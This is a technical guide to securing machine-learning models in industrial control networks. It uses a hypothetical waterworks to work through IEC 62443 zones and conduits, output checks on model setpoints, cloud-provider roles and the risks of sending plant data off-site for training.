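# Securing AI model training, inference and deployment in industrial control networks

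## Industrial control networks and what an AI system adds to them

An industrial control network links the computers that monitor and run physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks or the circuit breakers of a power grid. Engineers call these systems operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from office information technology (IT). OT networks used to be isolated and run on proprietary protocols, but many now share hardware, operating systems and connections with business networks. Plant owners commonly protect them by grouping equipment into zones and allowing traffic between zones only through controlled channels.

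A machine-learning system adds four data flows to a control network's existing channels: plant records for training, live data for inference, results sent back to the plant, and occasional model updates. Securing the system largely means securing these flows without disrupting the control that keeps the plant running.

### The control loop

A hypothetical waterworks pumps treated water into a storage tank that supplies a town. The sensor, a flow meter on the pump outlet, sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats a short cycle of reading inputs, running the control program and updating outputs. The program compares the measured flow with a setpoint, the target value, say 400 cubic metres an hour. If the flow is too low, the PLC commands the actuator, which is the pump's motor drive, to speed up. The flow rises, and the next cycle starts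 from the meter's new reading. Each cycle takes milliseconds, according to *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025).

Something also has to choose the setpoint. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, describes in its 2023 guide to OT security how engineers nest loops, so that a slower loop supplies the setpoint of a faster one, with cycle times anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. In the waterworks the fast loop holds the pump flow, and an operator or a simple rule picks the flow to hold. The tank level *h* then follows from the inflow, the town's demand and the tank's surface area *A*:

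dh/dt = (inflow − demand) / A

Suppose a tank has a surface of 500 square metres and demand is 300 cubic metres an hour. At an inflow setpoint of 400 cubic metres an hour, the level rises 20 centimetres an hour. At 700, it rises 80 centimetres an hour, and a tank with two metres to spare overflows in two and a half hours. The PLC would hold 700 as accurately as it held 400. Nothing in the fast loop checks whether the setpoint makes sense, which matters a good deal once a model supplies the setpoint.

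Operators monitor the process on an operator station, a screen that shows readings and alarms and lets them change setpoints. Where the equipment is spread over many sites, as in water distribution, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the readings centrally. It polls the field devices at fixed intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds) and can send them new setpoints. A database called a historian stores the measurements with timestamps. Engineers use it for trend analysis and regulatory reports, and it is the obvious place to look for training data.

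Some plants also have a safety instrumented system, with separate sensors, logic and actuators that bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a fixed limit. NIST associates these systems mostly with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. A waterworks might have only an independent high-level switch that cuts power to the pumps. Both safeguards need to be independent of the ordinary control system so that a fault there does not disable them. Designers traditionally kept control and safety systems physically separate, though some modern products let them communicate. Vardhan and colleagues cite the Triton malware, which in 2017 got into the safety instrumented systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant.

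### Why confidentiality comes last

Office security usually begins with keeping information secret. In OT, NIST treats safety as the overriding priority, followed by integrity and availability, and then confidentiality. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ranks availability ahead of integrity but also puts confidentiality last.

The reasons are physical. The town still has water if a stranger copies the tank's level readings, but the tank can run dry or overflow if the PLC stops or someone alters a command on its way to the pump.

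This ranking conflicts with much ordinary security practice. An office can reboot a server to install a patch, whereas a plant may have to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead and test the patch first. Vardhan and colleagues note that controllers commonly stay in service for 15 to 25 years, well past the end of vendor support, and older ones often lack the computing power for encryption. NIST's rule for conflicts is that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Confidentiality still matters because process data can expose proprietary recipes or a facility's layout, and it matters more when a plant starts sending years of records to an outside party for training.

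### Levels, zones and conduits

Engineers usually describe the layout of a plant's systems with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from the physical process up to the business.

| Purdue level | What sits there | In the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Flow meter, level gauge, pump drive |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that holds the pump flow |
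| 2 | Local supervision: SCADA, operator stations | The operator's screen |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and records | The historian |
| 3.5 | Demilitarized zone (DMZ) | A copy of the historian for outside readers |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, planning, email |

The DMZ is a buffer network between the control network and everything outside it. Practitioners added it to the original model so that business systems would not connect directly to plant systems. NIST recommends firewall rules that allow traffic only between adjacent levels, so a computer at Level 4 has no direct path to anything at Level 2 or below. For stronger separation, a plant can install a one-way gateway, or data diode, whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. A gateway between Levels 2 and 3 that passes data upward shields the controllers from a compromise at higher levels.

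An asset's Purdue level shows where it sits in the hierarchy but not how much protection it needs. For example, a controller that doses chlorine and one that opens a car-park barrier may both be at Level 1. Cloud services also fit poorly into the hierarchy. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues report that engineers increasingly treat the Purdue model as a baseline rather than a finished architecture.

IEC 62443, the main international series of security standards for industrial automation, starts from risk instead. The International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC, develops it jointly with the ISA99 committee of the International Society of Automation. Under the series, a plant owner assesses the risks and divides the system into zones, groups of assets with the same security requirements. A conduit is a controlled communication channel between zones. Each zone and each conduit then gets a target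 security level, which expresses how capable an attacker it should withstand:

- Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, such as an employee's mistake.
- Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by simple means, with few resources and general skills.
- Level 3 covers sophisticated attacks by people with moderate resources who know control systems.
- Level 4 covers sophisticated attacks with extended resources and high motivation, typically the work of states.

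The security requirements themselves fall under seven headings, the foundational requirements:

1. Identification and authentication control: establish who or what is connecting.
2. Use control: let each user or device do only what its role allows.
3. System integrity: prevent unauthorized changes to the system.
4. Data confidentiality: keep information from unauthorized readers.
5. Restricted data flow: use zones and conduits to stop traffic from moving freely.
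6. Timely response to events: detect, log and react to security events.
7. Resource availability: keep the system running under stress or attack.

A security level is, strictly, a list of seven numbers, one per requirement. IEC's overview of the series gives the example (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3). In that zone the owner wants strong authentication, use control, integrity and availability, but very little confidentiality, which is the fourth number. The owner can therefore write the ranking from the previous section directly into the specification. The series also allows compensating countermeasures, so a plant can reach a level even if a twenty-year-old PLC cannot meet every requirement itself. For example, the plant could put a firewall in front of a controller that has no password function.

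IEC 62443 is a voluntary standard that gains force through procurement contracts and regulators. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues report that some EU member states have begun to accept it as evidence of compliance with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services.

### Training, inference and updates

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. During training, software adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit past data well. Inference is running the trained model on new data to get an output. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, so a faulty model stays faulty until someone replaces it. A model update usually replaces more than the weights. The model package also contains the preprocessing, configuration and software the model needs to run, and the records the plant needs to verify it.

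Model updates are hard to avoid because of drift, the loss of accuracy as the plant or its data move away from what the training data covered. If a new housing estate changes the shape of the morning peak in water demand, a model with last year's weights will still forecast the old peak.

Official guidance on this combination of AI and OT is recent. On 3 December 2025 nine government agencies published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It wrote the document with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, in collaboration with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the national cybersecurity authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance concentrates on machine learning, large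 language models (LLMs, which generate text in response to prompts) and AI agents, which can start actions on their own. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how developers build it securely.
2. Consider whether AI has a sound use in the plant, and what it would mean for data, suppliers and existing equipment.
3. Establish governance and assurance, which includes testing.
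4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices. (The document's introduction words this one as safety and security practices.)

All of the guidance is voluntary, and its disclaimer rules out any new requirement or legal obligation. CISA and its partners also concede that current international AI standards broadly fit IT environments rather than plants. Owners therefore have an established standard for the network but only recommendations for the AI, and they have to combine the two without much official help.

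### Three uses, sorted by consequence

CISA and its partners map AI applications onto the Purdue levels, with predictive models typically at Levels 0 to 3 and LLMs in the business layers. The mapping helps identify where a model gets its data, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong output can do, since a Level 3 model may only schedule maintenance or may change setpoints. For security, it makes more sense to sort uses by what happens after a wrong output.

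Maintenance advice is the least risky use. CISA's fictional example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the risk CISA names is that the owner replaces equipment too early. A missed failure would cost more, but engineers have weeks to compare the prediction with their own inspections, and the model needs only read access to plant data.

Advice to an operator works on a shorter timescale. The model displays a recommended pump flow, and the operator decides whether to enter it. The operator is a safeguard as long as they check the number. CISA warns that staff can come to rely on automation and lose the skills to run the plant without it. If an operator accepts every recommendation without reading it, the model in effect controls the pump, even if the design documents describe it as advisory.

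When an AI system changes setpoints directly, no person acts between its output and the controller. CISA urges caution here because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

The same model, with unchanged weights, can be used for advice one month and for control the next. The only difference on the network may be a single write permission. An owner who assessed the risk of the advisory use should still not apply that assessment to the control use.

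### Four new flows in the waterworks

Suppose the waterworks buys a model that forecasts demand and proposes a pump-flow setpoint every fifteen minutes to keep the tank level within its band at the lowest electricity cost. A supplier trains the model off-site. The existing traffic between sensors, PLC, operator station and historian stays the same, and the model adds four data flows.

The historian holds years of levels, flows and pump states. A large batch of these records leaves the site for initial training, and further batches follow before each retraining. Delays in these transfers are harmless. The risks are that unauthorized people could read the records or that someone could alter them, because the model will reproduce whatever patterns they contain.

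Live data go to wherever the model runs, which may be a server at Level 3 or the supplier's cloud. The volume is small, but the readings must be current, because a setpoint based on a two-hour-old tank level is calculated for conditions that have since changed. False readings in the live data cause even a sound model to produce bad outputs.

Model outputs travel back towards the PLC. Each is a single number with a time stamp, but it is the only content in the four flows that can move water within minutes. By the earlier calculation, a setpoint of 700 leaves two and a half hours before the tank overflows, a longer margin than many chemical processes allow.

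New model versions arrive a few times a year. Anyone who tampers with a delivery can influence every setpoint until the next delivery, and the individual outputs may look normal.

A one-way gateway that only lets data leave the plant works very well for training data, and also for live data if the model runs outside the plant. But outputs from such a model have to travel inward, as do new versions wherever the model runs, and the gateway blocks both. An owner who wants the benefits of the model therefore has to open some inward path, and most of the design work goes into restricting that path. The first part of that work is changing the zones and conduits to accommodate it.

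### The current threat to controllers

Attackers already target PLCs directly. In August 2026 the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned of one such campaign in NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). Paganini's *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) gives the joint advisory's number as AA26-231A. The attackers look for poorly protected Siemens controllers reachable from the internet, and they use AI to write scripts that exploit known weaknesses. Water and wastewater is among the most targeted sectors, and the affected models include safety controllers.

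The agencies judge that the attackers are probably scouting and building capability for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The FBI's April 2026 advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, covers attacks on internet-facing controllers, including models from another manufacturer, Rockwell Automation.

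The attackers in the Siemens campaign use AI, and a plant without any AI is just as exposed to them. They disguise their scripts as legitimate monitoring tools, and the NSA and its partners tell defenders to look for connections from machines other than engineering workstations and for access patterns that suggest automated scripts. The collector that feeds live data to a model at the waterworks is a new monitoring tool, and if it reads directly from the PLC, it will show both signs every day. Unless the plant records the collector's address and normal behaviour before switching it on, staff will have trouble distinguishing it from the attackers' scripts.

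## Drawing zones and conduits around an AI system

A plant that installs a model has to decide which zone each new machine belongs to and what may pass between zones. IEC 62443-3-2, *Security risk assessment for system design* (2020), sets out the procedure. The owner defines the system, assesses its worst-case risk, partitions it into zones and conduits, sets target security levels and documents the result. These steps suit a system on one site with one owner. At the waterworks, a supplier trains the model on its own premises, a server at the plant runs it, and its outputs act on a pump. Several of the steps therefore require decisions that were not needed for a conventional pumping station.

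### Defining the system

The owner begins by listing the assets in the "system under consideration", marking its perimeter and identifying every access point. At a conventional pumping station, the owner can do this by walking around the site with a drawing. The model server is easy to add to the list, but the supplier's training machines are harder because the waterworks does not own them, cannot scan them and probably shares them with the supplier's other customers.

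If the owner leaves the supplier's training systems out of the zones and conduits, the model package looks like any other software delivery, and nobody later examines how the supplier produced the weights. Including those systems means the owner has to assess equipment it cannot inspect. It is probably better to include them but assess only what a contract can require the supplier to do and prove, such as restricting who may change the training data.

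An asset list based on the plant's Purdue diagram can be incomplete. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, points out that a small vibration sensor can now connect straight to the cloud, bypassing every higher level of the model, and that the Purdue model originally described functions, not a security architecture. AWS sells such cloud services, but an owner can easily check its claim by asking which devices on site have their own mobile connection.

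### Assessing the worst case

The initial risk assessment covers the worst that could happen if nothing prevented it. In the waterworks, a setpoint of 700 cubic metres an hour would overflow the tank. A setpoint of zero is arguably worse, because the town would lose its supply. With demand at 300 cubic metres an hour and no inflow, the level falls 60 centimetres an hour, so a tank holding three metres of water runs dry in five hours.

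The initial assessment ignores all safeguards, including an operator who would notice a bad recommendation. A model that only advises therefore gets the same initial rating as one that writes setpoints itself. This forces the owner to list the operator's review as a countermeasure later and show that it works.

Model drift is hard to fit into this step. A cyber risk assessment starts from threats, and even the lowest security level assumes some kind of violation. A model whose forecasts have slowly become outdated involves no violation, but it can propose the same bad setpoint as an attacker would. An owner who follows the procedure exactly could therefore leave drift out of the assessment.

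### Partitioning

The owner then sorts the assets into zones. IEC 62443-3-2 requires control assets to be separate from business assets, and safety-related assets to be separate from everything else. It also recommends separate zones for wireless devices, for devices that connect only temporarily, and for devices that connect through outside networks. At the waterworks, a supplier technician's laptop connects only temporarily, and the supplier's training machines connect through outside networks.

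The model server should go in the control zone because it proposes setpoints, though it could arguably go in the business zone because its purpose is to save electricity.

Training and inference belong in separate zones even if one supplier looks after both. The training zone holds years of records and can be down for a week without disrupting the plant. The inference zone holds only a few hours of readings, but its outputs can change water flows within minutes. If they shared a zone, the owner would have to apply the stricter of the two standards to everything in it for each security requirement, or leave something underprotected.

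CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a US government guide to bringing zero-trust security into plants, recommends that each zone be able to keep its critical functions running without outside networks. For the waterworks, this means that the PLC and the operator station must sit together in a zone that can hold the tank level with the model switched off. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance (ISAGCA), an industry group that promotes the IEC 62443 series, notes in *Zero Trust Outcomes Using ISA/IEC 62443 Standards* (2024) that safety may require physical separation where logical separation would otherwise be enough. The tank's independent high-level switch should have no network connection.

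### Setting target levels

The owner compares each zone's initial risk with the risk it is prepared to tolerate, and carries out a detailed assessment if the initial risk is higher. For each threat, the owner identifies the weaknesses it could exploit, estimates the consequences and likelihood without countermeasures, and sets the target security level. The owner then takes existing countermeasures into account, calculates the remaining risk, and adds more countermeasures if it is still too high.

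Suppose the waterworks rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and tolerates scores up to 6. Tampering with a model package on its way to the plant might rate 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, a score of 12. If staff verify the supplier's digital signature before installing the package, likelihood falls to 2 and the score to 8. If an output check also blocks setpoints that would overflow or empty the tank, impact falls to 3 and the score to 6, the highest tolerable score.

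The arithmetic is crude, and few plants have enough experience with setpoint models to estimate likelihoods. The standard does not prescribe a formula for the target level. Some owners derive it from the gap between unmitigated and tolerable risk, while others pick the level whose definition matches the attacker they expect. For a new kind of system, the second method is probably more reliable, because it requires judging who might attack rather than guessing how often.

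### Documenting the result

The procedure ends with a requirements specification, which the owner's management must approve. It contains the zone and conduit drawings, the characteristics of each zone, the tolerable risk, the expected threats and the assumptions behind the assessment. For an AI system, the assumptions need the most care, because one such as "the operator reviews every recommendation" can stop being true without any change to the network.

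Retraining also poses a problem, because it replaces the component that decides the setpoints without changing the zone and conduit drawing. CISA and its partners recommend that engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff formally review every change to a plant, with a full backup before and after the change. A complete new risk assessment for each retraining would be excessive. A sensible rule is to put new weights alone through the change review, and to reopen the risk assessment for a new input, output, host or write permission.

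### Which cloud functions belong to the control system

Many suppliers prefer to run the model in their own cloud, so the owner needs to know whether IEC 62443 applies there. In 2024 ISAGCA and the certification programme ISASecure published a report on this question, *IIoT System Implementation and Certification Based on ISA/IEC 62443 Standards*. IIoT, the industrial internet of things, means plant devices and services that connect through the internet. According to ISA's summary of the report, the standard applies if the cloud function can "directly or indirectly change the physical state of the equipment under control".

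Four versions of a cloud service for the waterworks show how the test works. The ratings are illustrative.

| Cloud function | Path to the pump | Does the test cover it? | Initial risk | Target level for integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly energy report | Managers read it and may revise a budget | Only on an absurdly wide reading | Low | 1 |
| Forecast of pump failures | A crew inspects the pump and may take it out of service | Literally yes, after days or weeks | Moderate | 2 |
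| Recommended flow on the operator's screen | The operator enters the number | Yes, indirectly | High | 2 if operators demonstrably check it, otherwise 3 |
| Flow setpoint sent to the PLC | Software passes it on | Yes, directly | High | 3 |

The energy report and the written setpoint are easy to classify. Other cases are harder because the word "indirectly" doesn't limit how long the chain of influence can be. A weather forecast changes how people water their gardens, which eventually changes how the pump runs, but nobody would put the national weather service in a control zone. On the other hand, if an influence never counted as indirect once a human decision was involved, a supplier could avoid the standard by adding an "accept" button.

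The advisory model is the hard case because its operator may not catch a wrong recommendation. The model makes a recommendation every fifteen minutes, or 96 a day, and an operator who has seen several thousand good ones has little reason to study the next. A supplier could fairly argue that the operator is trained, has the real tank level on the same screen and remains responsible for the pump. But whether a person has the time and independent information to catch a wrong number, and actually does so, is a more useful criterion than whether a person is present. The crew that inspects a pump before dismantling it easily meets this criterion.

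The definition of an essential function gives another reason to include advisory models. ISAGCA lists three such functions: the safety function, the control function, and the operator's ability to view and manipulate the equipment. Showing a recommendation next to the measured tank level leaves the operator's view intact, but replacing the measured level with the model's prediction does not, and a fault in the cloud would then show the operator a false level. Extending a risk assessment to one more server takes little work, so the waterworks should treat the advisory version as covered.

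The same reasoning applies to the machines used for training. They never send anything to the pump, but the weights they produce influence every setpoint. This is a clear case of indirect change, and it supports the earlier decision to include the training machines in the system.

### The missing role of cloud provider

IEC 62443 assigns duties by role. Asset owners follow Part 2-1, service providers that integrate or maintain systems follow Part 2-4, and product suppliers follow Parts 4-1 and 4-2. ISA's summary of the 2024 report notes that the series does not define the role of cloud provider, which combines aspects of all three. A cloud provider builds the platform as a supplier would, maintains it as a service provider would, and runs it day to day as an asset owner would run an on-site server.

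Suppose the waterworks' supplier rents its training machines from a large cloud company. The cloud company patches the physical machines and controls who enters the building. The supplier manages the operating systems, user accounts and training software. The waterworks has a contract only with the supplier, not with the cloud company whose disks hold its records. No part of the series specifies which of the three must detect an intruder on those disks or tell the others.

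Until that changes, the waterworks has to rely on contracts. It could require its supplier to name the cloud company, pass the plant's security requirements on to that company, and report any breach of the training zone within a fixed time. Certification is not yet an alternative because, according to the 2024 report, certification schemes for such systems are possible only once the standards have been updated for them.

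### Two other ways to draw the lines

NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has its own recommendation for getting data out of plants, NE 177. It defines three zones: core process control, monitoring and optimization on the premises, and monitoring and optimization off the premises (*NE 177 is newly published*, 2021). A security gateway passes data out of the core in one direction only. Two protection profiles, BASIC and EXTENDED, draw on IEC 62443-3-3 and correspond to different security levels.

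An owner can apply the scheme in an afternoon. At the waterworks, the PLC is in the core, an on-site model server is in the second zone, and the supplier's training machines are in the third. The gateway suits the training and live data, but NE 177 provides no path back to the core for the model's outputs. NAMUR's separate recommendation, NE 178, covers requests to the core with a scheme called Verification of Request.

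Three zones are also rather few. Everything on the premises but outside the core shares one zone, so the historian, the model server and any component that checks the model's outputs would be in the same zone unless the owner subdivides it. There would then be no zone boundary between an intruder on the model server and the checking component.

In December 2025, IEC tried to bring the series up to date with Part 1-6, a specification for the industrial internet of things (*Security for industrial automation and control systems*, 2025). Its recommendations for owners follow much the same sequence as Part 3-2, covering how to identify the system, set target levels, choose between logical and physical separation, protect essential functions and redraw zone and conduit boundaries. It comes closest of any part in the series to addressing the missing role, because it also covers how owners and cloud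 providers share responsibilities under different kinds of cloud service and why the contract between them matters.

Part 1-6 is a Publicly Available Specification, which has a weaker status than a full standard and which IEC withdraws automatically after four years. It mainly refers owners to existing requirements in other parts of the series, and none of its headings mentions AI. An owner can use it for the cloud connection but has to work out alone what a training zone needs.

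### A partition for the waterworks

In the following partition, the model runs on site and writes setpoints through an output check, a component outside the model that accepts or rejects each proposed setpoint. The numbers are example target levels for the seven foundational requirements, in their usual order: authentication, use control, integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events, and availability. A real plant would derive its own target levels.

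| Zone | Assets | Target levels | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Flow meter, level gauge, PLC, pump drive, operator station, data collector | (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 3) | Skilled attackers already look for exposed PLCs |
| Safety | High-level switch and the relay that cuts power to the pumps | 3 for integrity and availability | Works without any network, so it has no conduit |
| Output check | Server that accepts or rejects proposed setpoints | (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 1) | Last barrier before the PLC |
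| Operations | Historian | (2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2) | Holds records for regulators but cannot command the pump |
| Inference | Model server and preprocessing software | (2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 1) | Altered weights would skew every proposal |
| DMZ | Copy of the historian, server that receives model packages | (2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2, 1) | All outside connections end here |
| Training | Supplier's copy of the records, training machines | (2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1) | One break-in could affect every customer |

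Nine conduits connect the zones. The arrows show which way the content travels.

| Conduit | Permitted content | Target levels | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control → operations | Time-stamped level, flow and pump state, through a one-way gateway | (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 2) | A return path would lead to the PLC |
| Operations → inference | The latest readings | (2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 1) | False readings produce bad proposals |
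| Inference → output check | One flow value every fifteen minutes, with time stamp and model version | (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 1) | The model needs to send nothing else |
| Control → output check | Current level and flow | (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 1) | The check should not depend on the historian |
| Output check → control | A new value for one data point, the flow setpoint | (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 1) | This message moves water |
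| Operations → DMZ | Copies of selected records | (2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2, 1) | Keeps outside readers away from the historian |
| DMZ → training | Encrypted batches of records | (2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1) | Records cross public networks |
| Training → DMZ | Signed model packages, a few times a year | (2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1) | The package determines later setpoints |
| DMZ → inference | Packages that staff have approved, during a planned window | (2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1) | Closed at all other times |

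For the first six requirements, each conduit takes the higher of the values assigned to the two zones it joins. Its availability value depends instead on what happens to the plant if the conduit fails. For eight of the nine conduits, a value of 1 is enough, because fallback control takes over or a transfer waits until the next week. The conduit to the historian needs a higher value because regulators expect complete records.

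All the zones that exist only because of the model therefore have a high number for integrity and a low one for availability. This is unusual in a control network, and it lets staff shut down the model server to patch it, or disconnect it on suspicion alone, without arranging an outage. They can no longer do this if the plant lets its fallback control deteriorate so far that the plant cannot run without the model.

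The output check has its own zone so that someone who takes over the model server still has to break into a better-protected machine before controlling the pump. The check also gets its readings directly from the control zone. If it and the model both relied on the historian, a single false tank level there would cause errors in both.

With a one-way gateway, the data collector must sit on the control side, because a historian normally requests readings from a PLC and the gateway cannot carry that request. The collector polls the PLC and pushes the results out through the gateway. A firewall would be cheaper and would let the collector stay with the historian, but a firewall that permits a connection also permits the replies, so the direction of data flow depends on how the firewall is configured.

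To run the model in advisory mode, the waterworks would end the conduit from the output check at the operator's screen and withhold permission to write to the PLC. CISA and its partners recommend setting read and write permissions at this level, for individual data points in a controller. Someone would then have to change a named permission to switch the model from advice to control, which makes the switch visible.

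### Turning a conduit into rules

A conduit on a drawing restricts traffic only once someone configures a firewall or gateway to enforce it, and the standards give little help with that. Medam and Quinelato (2026), in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, cite an observation by Jaatun and colleagues that guidance on implementing conduits is thin, and add that published methods stop at security goals or lists of controls and do not produce the rules a particular device enforces.

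For each rule, their own method records the goals it serves, the condition that triggers it, the action, the device that enforces it, whether it concerns identity or commands, and the requirement in the standard that it satisfies. The distinction between identity and commands matters because many older PLCs accept commands from any sender. A boundary check can establish who is connecting, but once a session is open, it cannot distinguish a request to read a value from a request to change one.

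Applied to the conduit from the output check to the PLC, the method would give a pair of rules along these lines:

| | Identity rule | Command rule |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Only the output check can reach the PLC through this conduit | The output check can change only the flow setpoint |
| Condition | A device tries to connect | A connected device sends a command |
| Action | Admit the output check's certificate, refuse all others | Allow a write to the setpoint, block every other write |
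| Enforced by | Network access server | Industrial firewall in front of the PLC |
| Requirement | Identification and authentication control | Use control |

Without the command rule, an intruder on the server that runs the output check could rewrite the PLC's program over a connection that the identity rule had correctly allowed.

Medam and Quinelato applied their method to a car factory and derived 23 rules from 37 threats and 24 security goals. The rules covered 11 of the 13 goals within the method's scope. A second example, a large battery storage system, yielded six rules. Three of the rules had no equivalent in the standards they cite, which suggests that an owner who works only from the standards would miss some. Both examples are desk exercises, and neither includes an AI model. They show that the method can produce rules, but they don't test whether those rules stop an attack or interrupt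 production.

### Whether a boundary is enough

Zero trust is a security strategy in which nobody gains access just by being on the right network. Each user or device has to prove its identity and permission, and defenders assume that an intruder may already be inside. In April 2026 CISA, the Department of War, the Department of Energy, the FBI and the State Department applied zero trust to plants and concluded that "traditional perimeter-based defenses and implicit trust models are no longer sufficient". Staff can bridge an air gap with a memory stick, misconfigure a virtual network, or write access rules so broad that the boundary has no effect. The agencies also tell owners not to buy components that depend on isolation for their security.

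This criticism applies to the waterworks' partition. If an attacker steals the model server's credentials, the conduit to the output check will carry the attacker's numbers just as it carries the model's, because both come from the right machine in the right format.

The agencies call segmentation one of the most effective controls in a plant. They want owners to keep enforcing and verifying it as a policy, with finer divisions inside each zone and monitoring at the boundaries. They also concede that applying office zero trust wholesale to plants is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Old controllers cannot authenticate anyone, and an operator in an emergency cannot wait for a second login factor.

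ISAGCA's reply to the general argument, published two years earlier, is that IEC 62443 already contains what zero trust requires. A protect surface in zero trust corresponds to a zone, and a network flow corresponds to a conduit. The series also has requirements for strong identity, least privilege and continuous monitoring. ISAGCA adds that, under Part 3-3, a security measure must not impair an essential function unless a risk assessment supports it. A login prompt that could lock the operator out of the pump controls would violate this restriction.

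The reply describes the standard largely correctly. An owner who sets authentication and use control to level 3 on a conduit has committed to checking every connection rather than trusting everything inside a perimeter. But ISAGCA promotes the series, and its comparison lists the standard's requirements without showing which ones plants have implemented. The US agencies observe that most plant networks run without authentication or encryption. An owner who draws zones but leaves the conduits open has that weakness regardless of what the standard requires.

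The two documents give similar advice on most practical points for an AI system. ISAGCA recommends that control components connect to the cloud only through an intermediate device in the DMZ, as the partition above does for training data. In both, proof of origin matters more than secrecy inside the plant. CISA and its partners prefer digital signatures to full encryption for time-sensitive messages, because with signatures an expired certificate need not halt the process. They want encryption for data entering or leaving the control network, especially over outside lines. The waterworks can therefore sign its setpoints without encrypting them inside the plant, but should encrypt the records it sends to the supplier.

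*Zero Trust For Electric OT*, from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American power grid, advises companies to introduce zero trust in office networks and the DMZ first, then in the plant once they have experience. The zones around a model are a good next step because they contain new servers that support modern authentication, and a mistake there disrupts a forecast rather than the plant's water supply.

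Zones and zero trust offer little protection against a model whose output is wrong. If drift or poisoned training data leads the genuine model to propose a flow of 700, the message still has a valid signature, comes from an authorized machine and changes a permitted data point, so only a check on the value itself can reject it.

### Standards in revision

The committee responsible for IEC 62443 is revising most of the series. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, lists eleven parts in progress, including the requirements for owners (2-1), service providers (2-4), systems (3-3) and components (4-2). The list also includes a report on lifecycles and roles (4-3), which would be a natural place to define the cloud provider. Part 3-2, which contains the partitioning procedure, is not on the list.

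At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Rudy Belliardi, the committee's secretary, gave his own opinion that security standards for manufacturing systems that rely heavily on AI are more urgent than the corresponding work on functional safety, and further behind. The project titles support his view. Functional safety has a published technical report on AI and a three-part standard in preparation, with requirements, guidance and examples. No part of IEC 62443, recent or in progress, has AI in its title. A new series on industrial software agents is under way, and Belliardi says it has to address security from the start.

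He explains that classical security relies on fixed roles, measurable risk, incidents that engineers can reproduce, and patches. But AI agents can change roles. The same input can produce different outputs, which makes risk hard to quantify and incidents hard to reproduce. A fault in a model may have no single component to patch, in which case the supplier has to retrain the model.

ISA (2025) sounds more confident than Belliardi. Its announcement of a position paper on industrial AI called ISA/IEC 62443 "a flexible, comprehensive framework" for reducing current and emerging vulnerabilities. They disagree less than this suggests, since ISA is describing the framework and Belliardi is listing what it still lacks, such as agreed tests, audit logs and terminology.

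How much of Belliardi's list applies depends on the model. The waterworks' forecaster has fixed weights, a single output and an unchanging role. If the plant stores each input with the model version, engineers can normally rerun an incident and get the same setpoint. Retraining in place of patching still applies to the forecaster, as does the shortage of agreed tests. Nearly every item would apply to an autonomous agent that chooses its own tools and exchanges messages with other agents, and an owner could not give it a stable place in a table like the ones above.

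The revision of Part 3-3 matters most to an owner who is partitioning a plant now, because Part 3-3 contains the requirements for each target level. The current edition dates from 2013, and a target level of 3 for integrity may require different measures under the next edition. The owner should therefore state in the specification which edition the target levels refer to, and in the supplier's contract who pays for any difference in cost.

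## Sending plant data off-site for training

The supplier needs several years of plant records to train the waterworks' model. These records describe how the plant works, and the owner cannot recall them once someone has copied them. The owner has to decide what to send, by which path and on what terms.

### What plant data reveal

Some plant data stay useful to an attacker for decades. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies, includes engineering data in this group, such as network diagrams, control logic, schematics and descriptions of operating sequences. It gives the example of knowing that address 1250 in a controller is a circuit breaker. That fact is unlikely to change within five years and may hold for 20 or more, which gives an attacker time to build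 and test malware for that particular plant.

Measurements such as flows and pressures go out of date faster, so a week-old tank level is of little use to anyone planning an attack. But a long series can show when a factory runs its night shift, and readings from household water meters are personal data. CISA and its partners note that a model trained on measurements may retain them in statistical form after the owner has deleted the originals.

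The two groups overlap more than the agencies' division suggests, because long-lived facts can follow from short-lived readings. Rearranging the tank equation from the first section gives the tank's surface area:

A = (inflow − demand) / (dh/dt)

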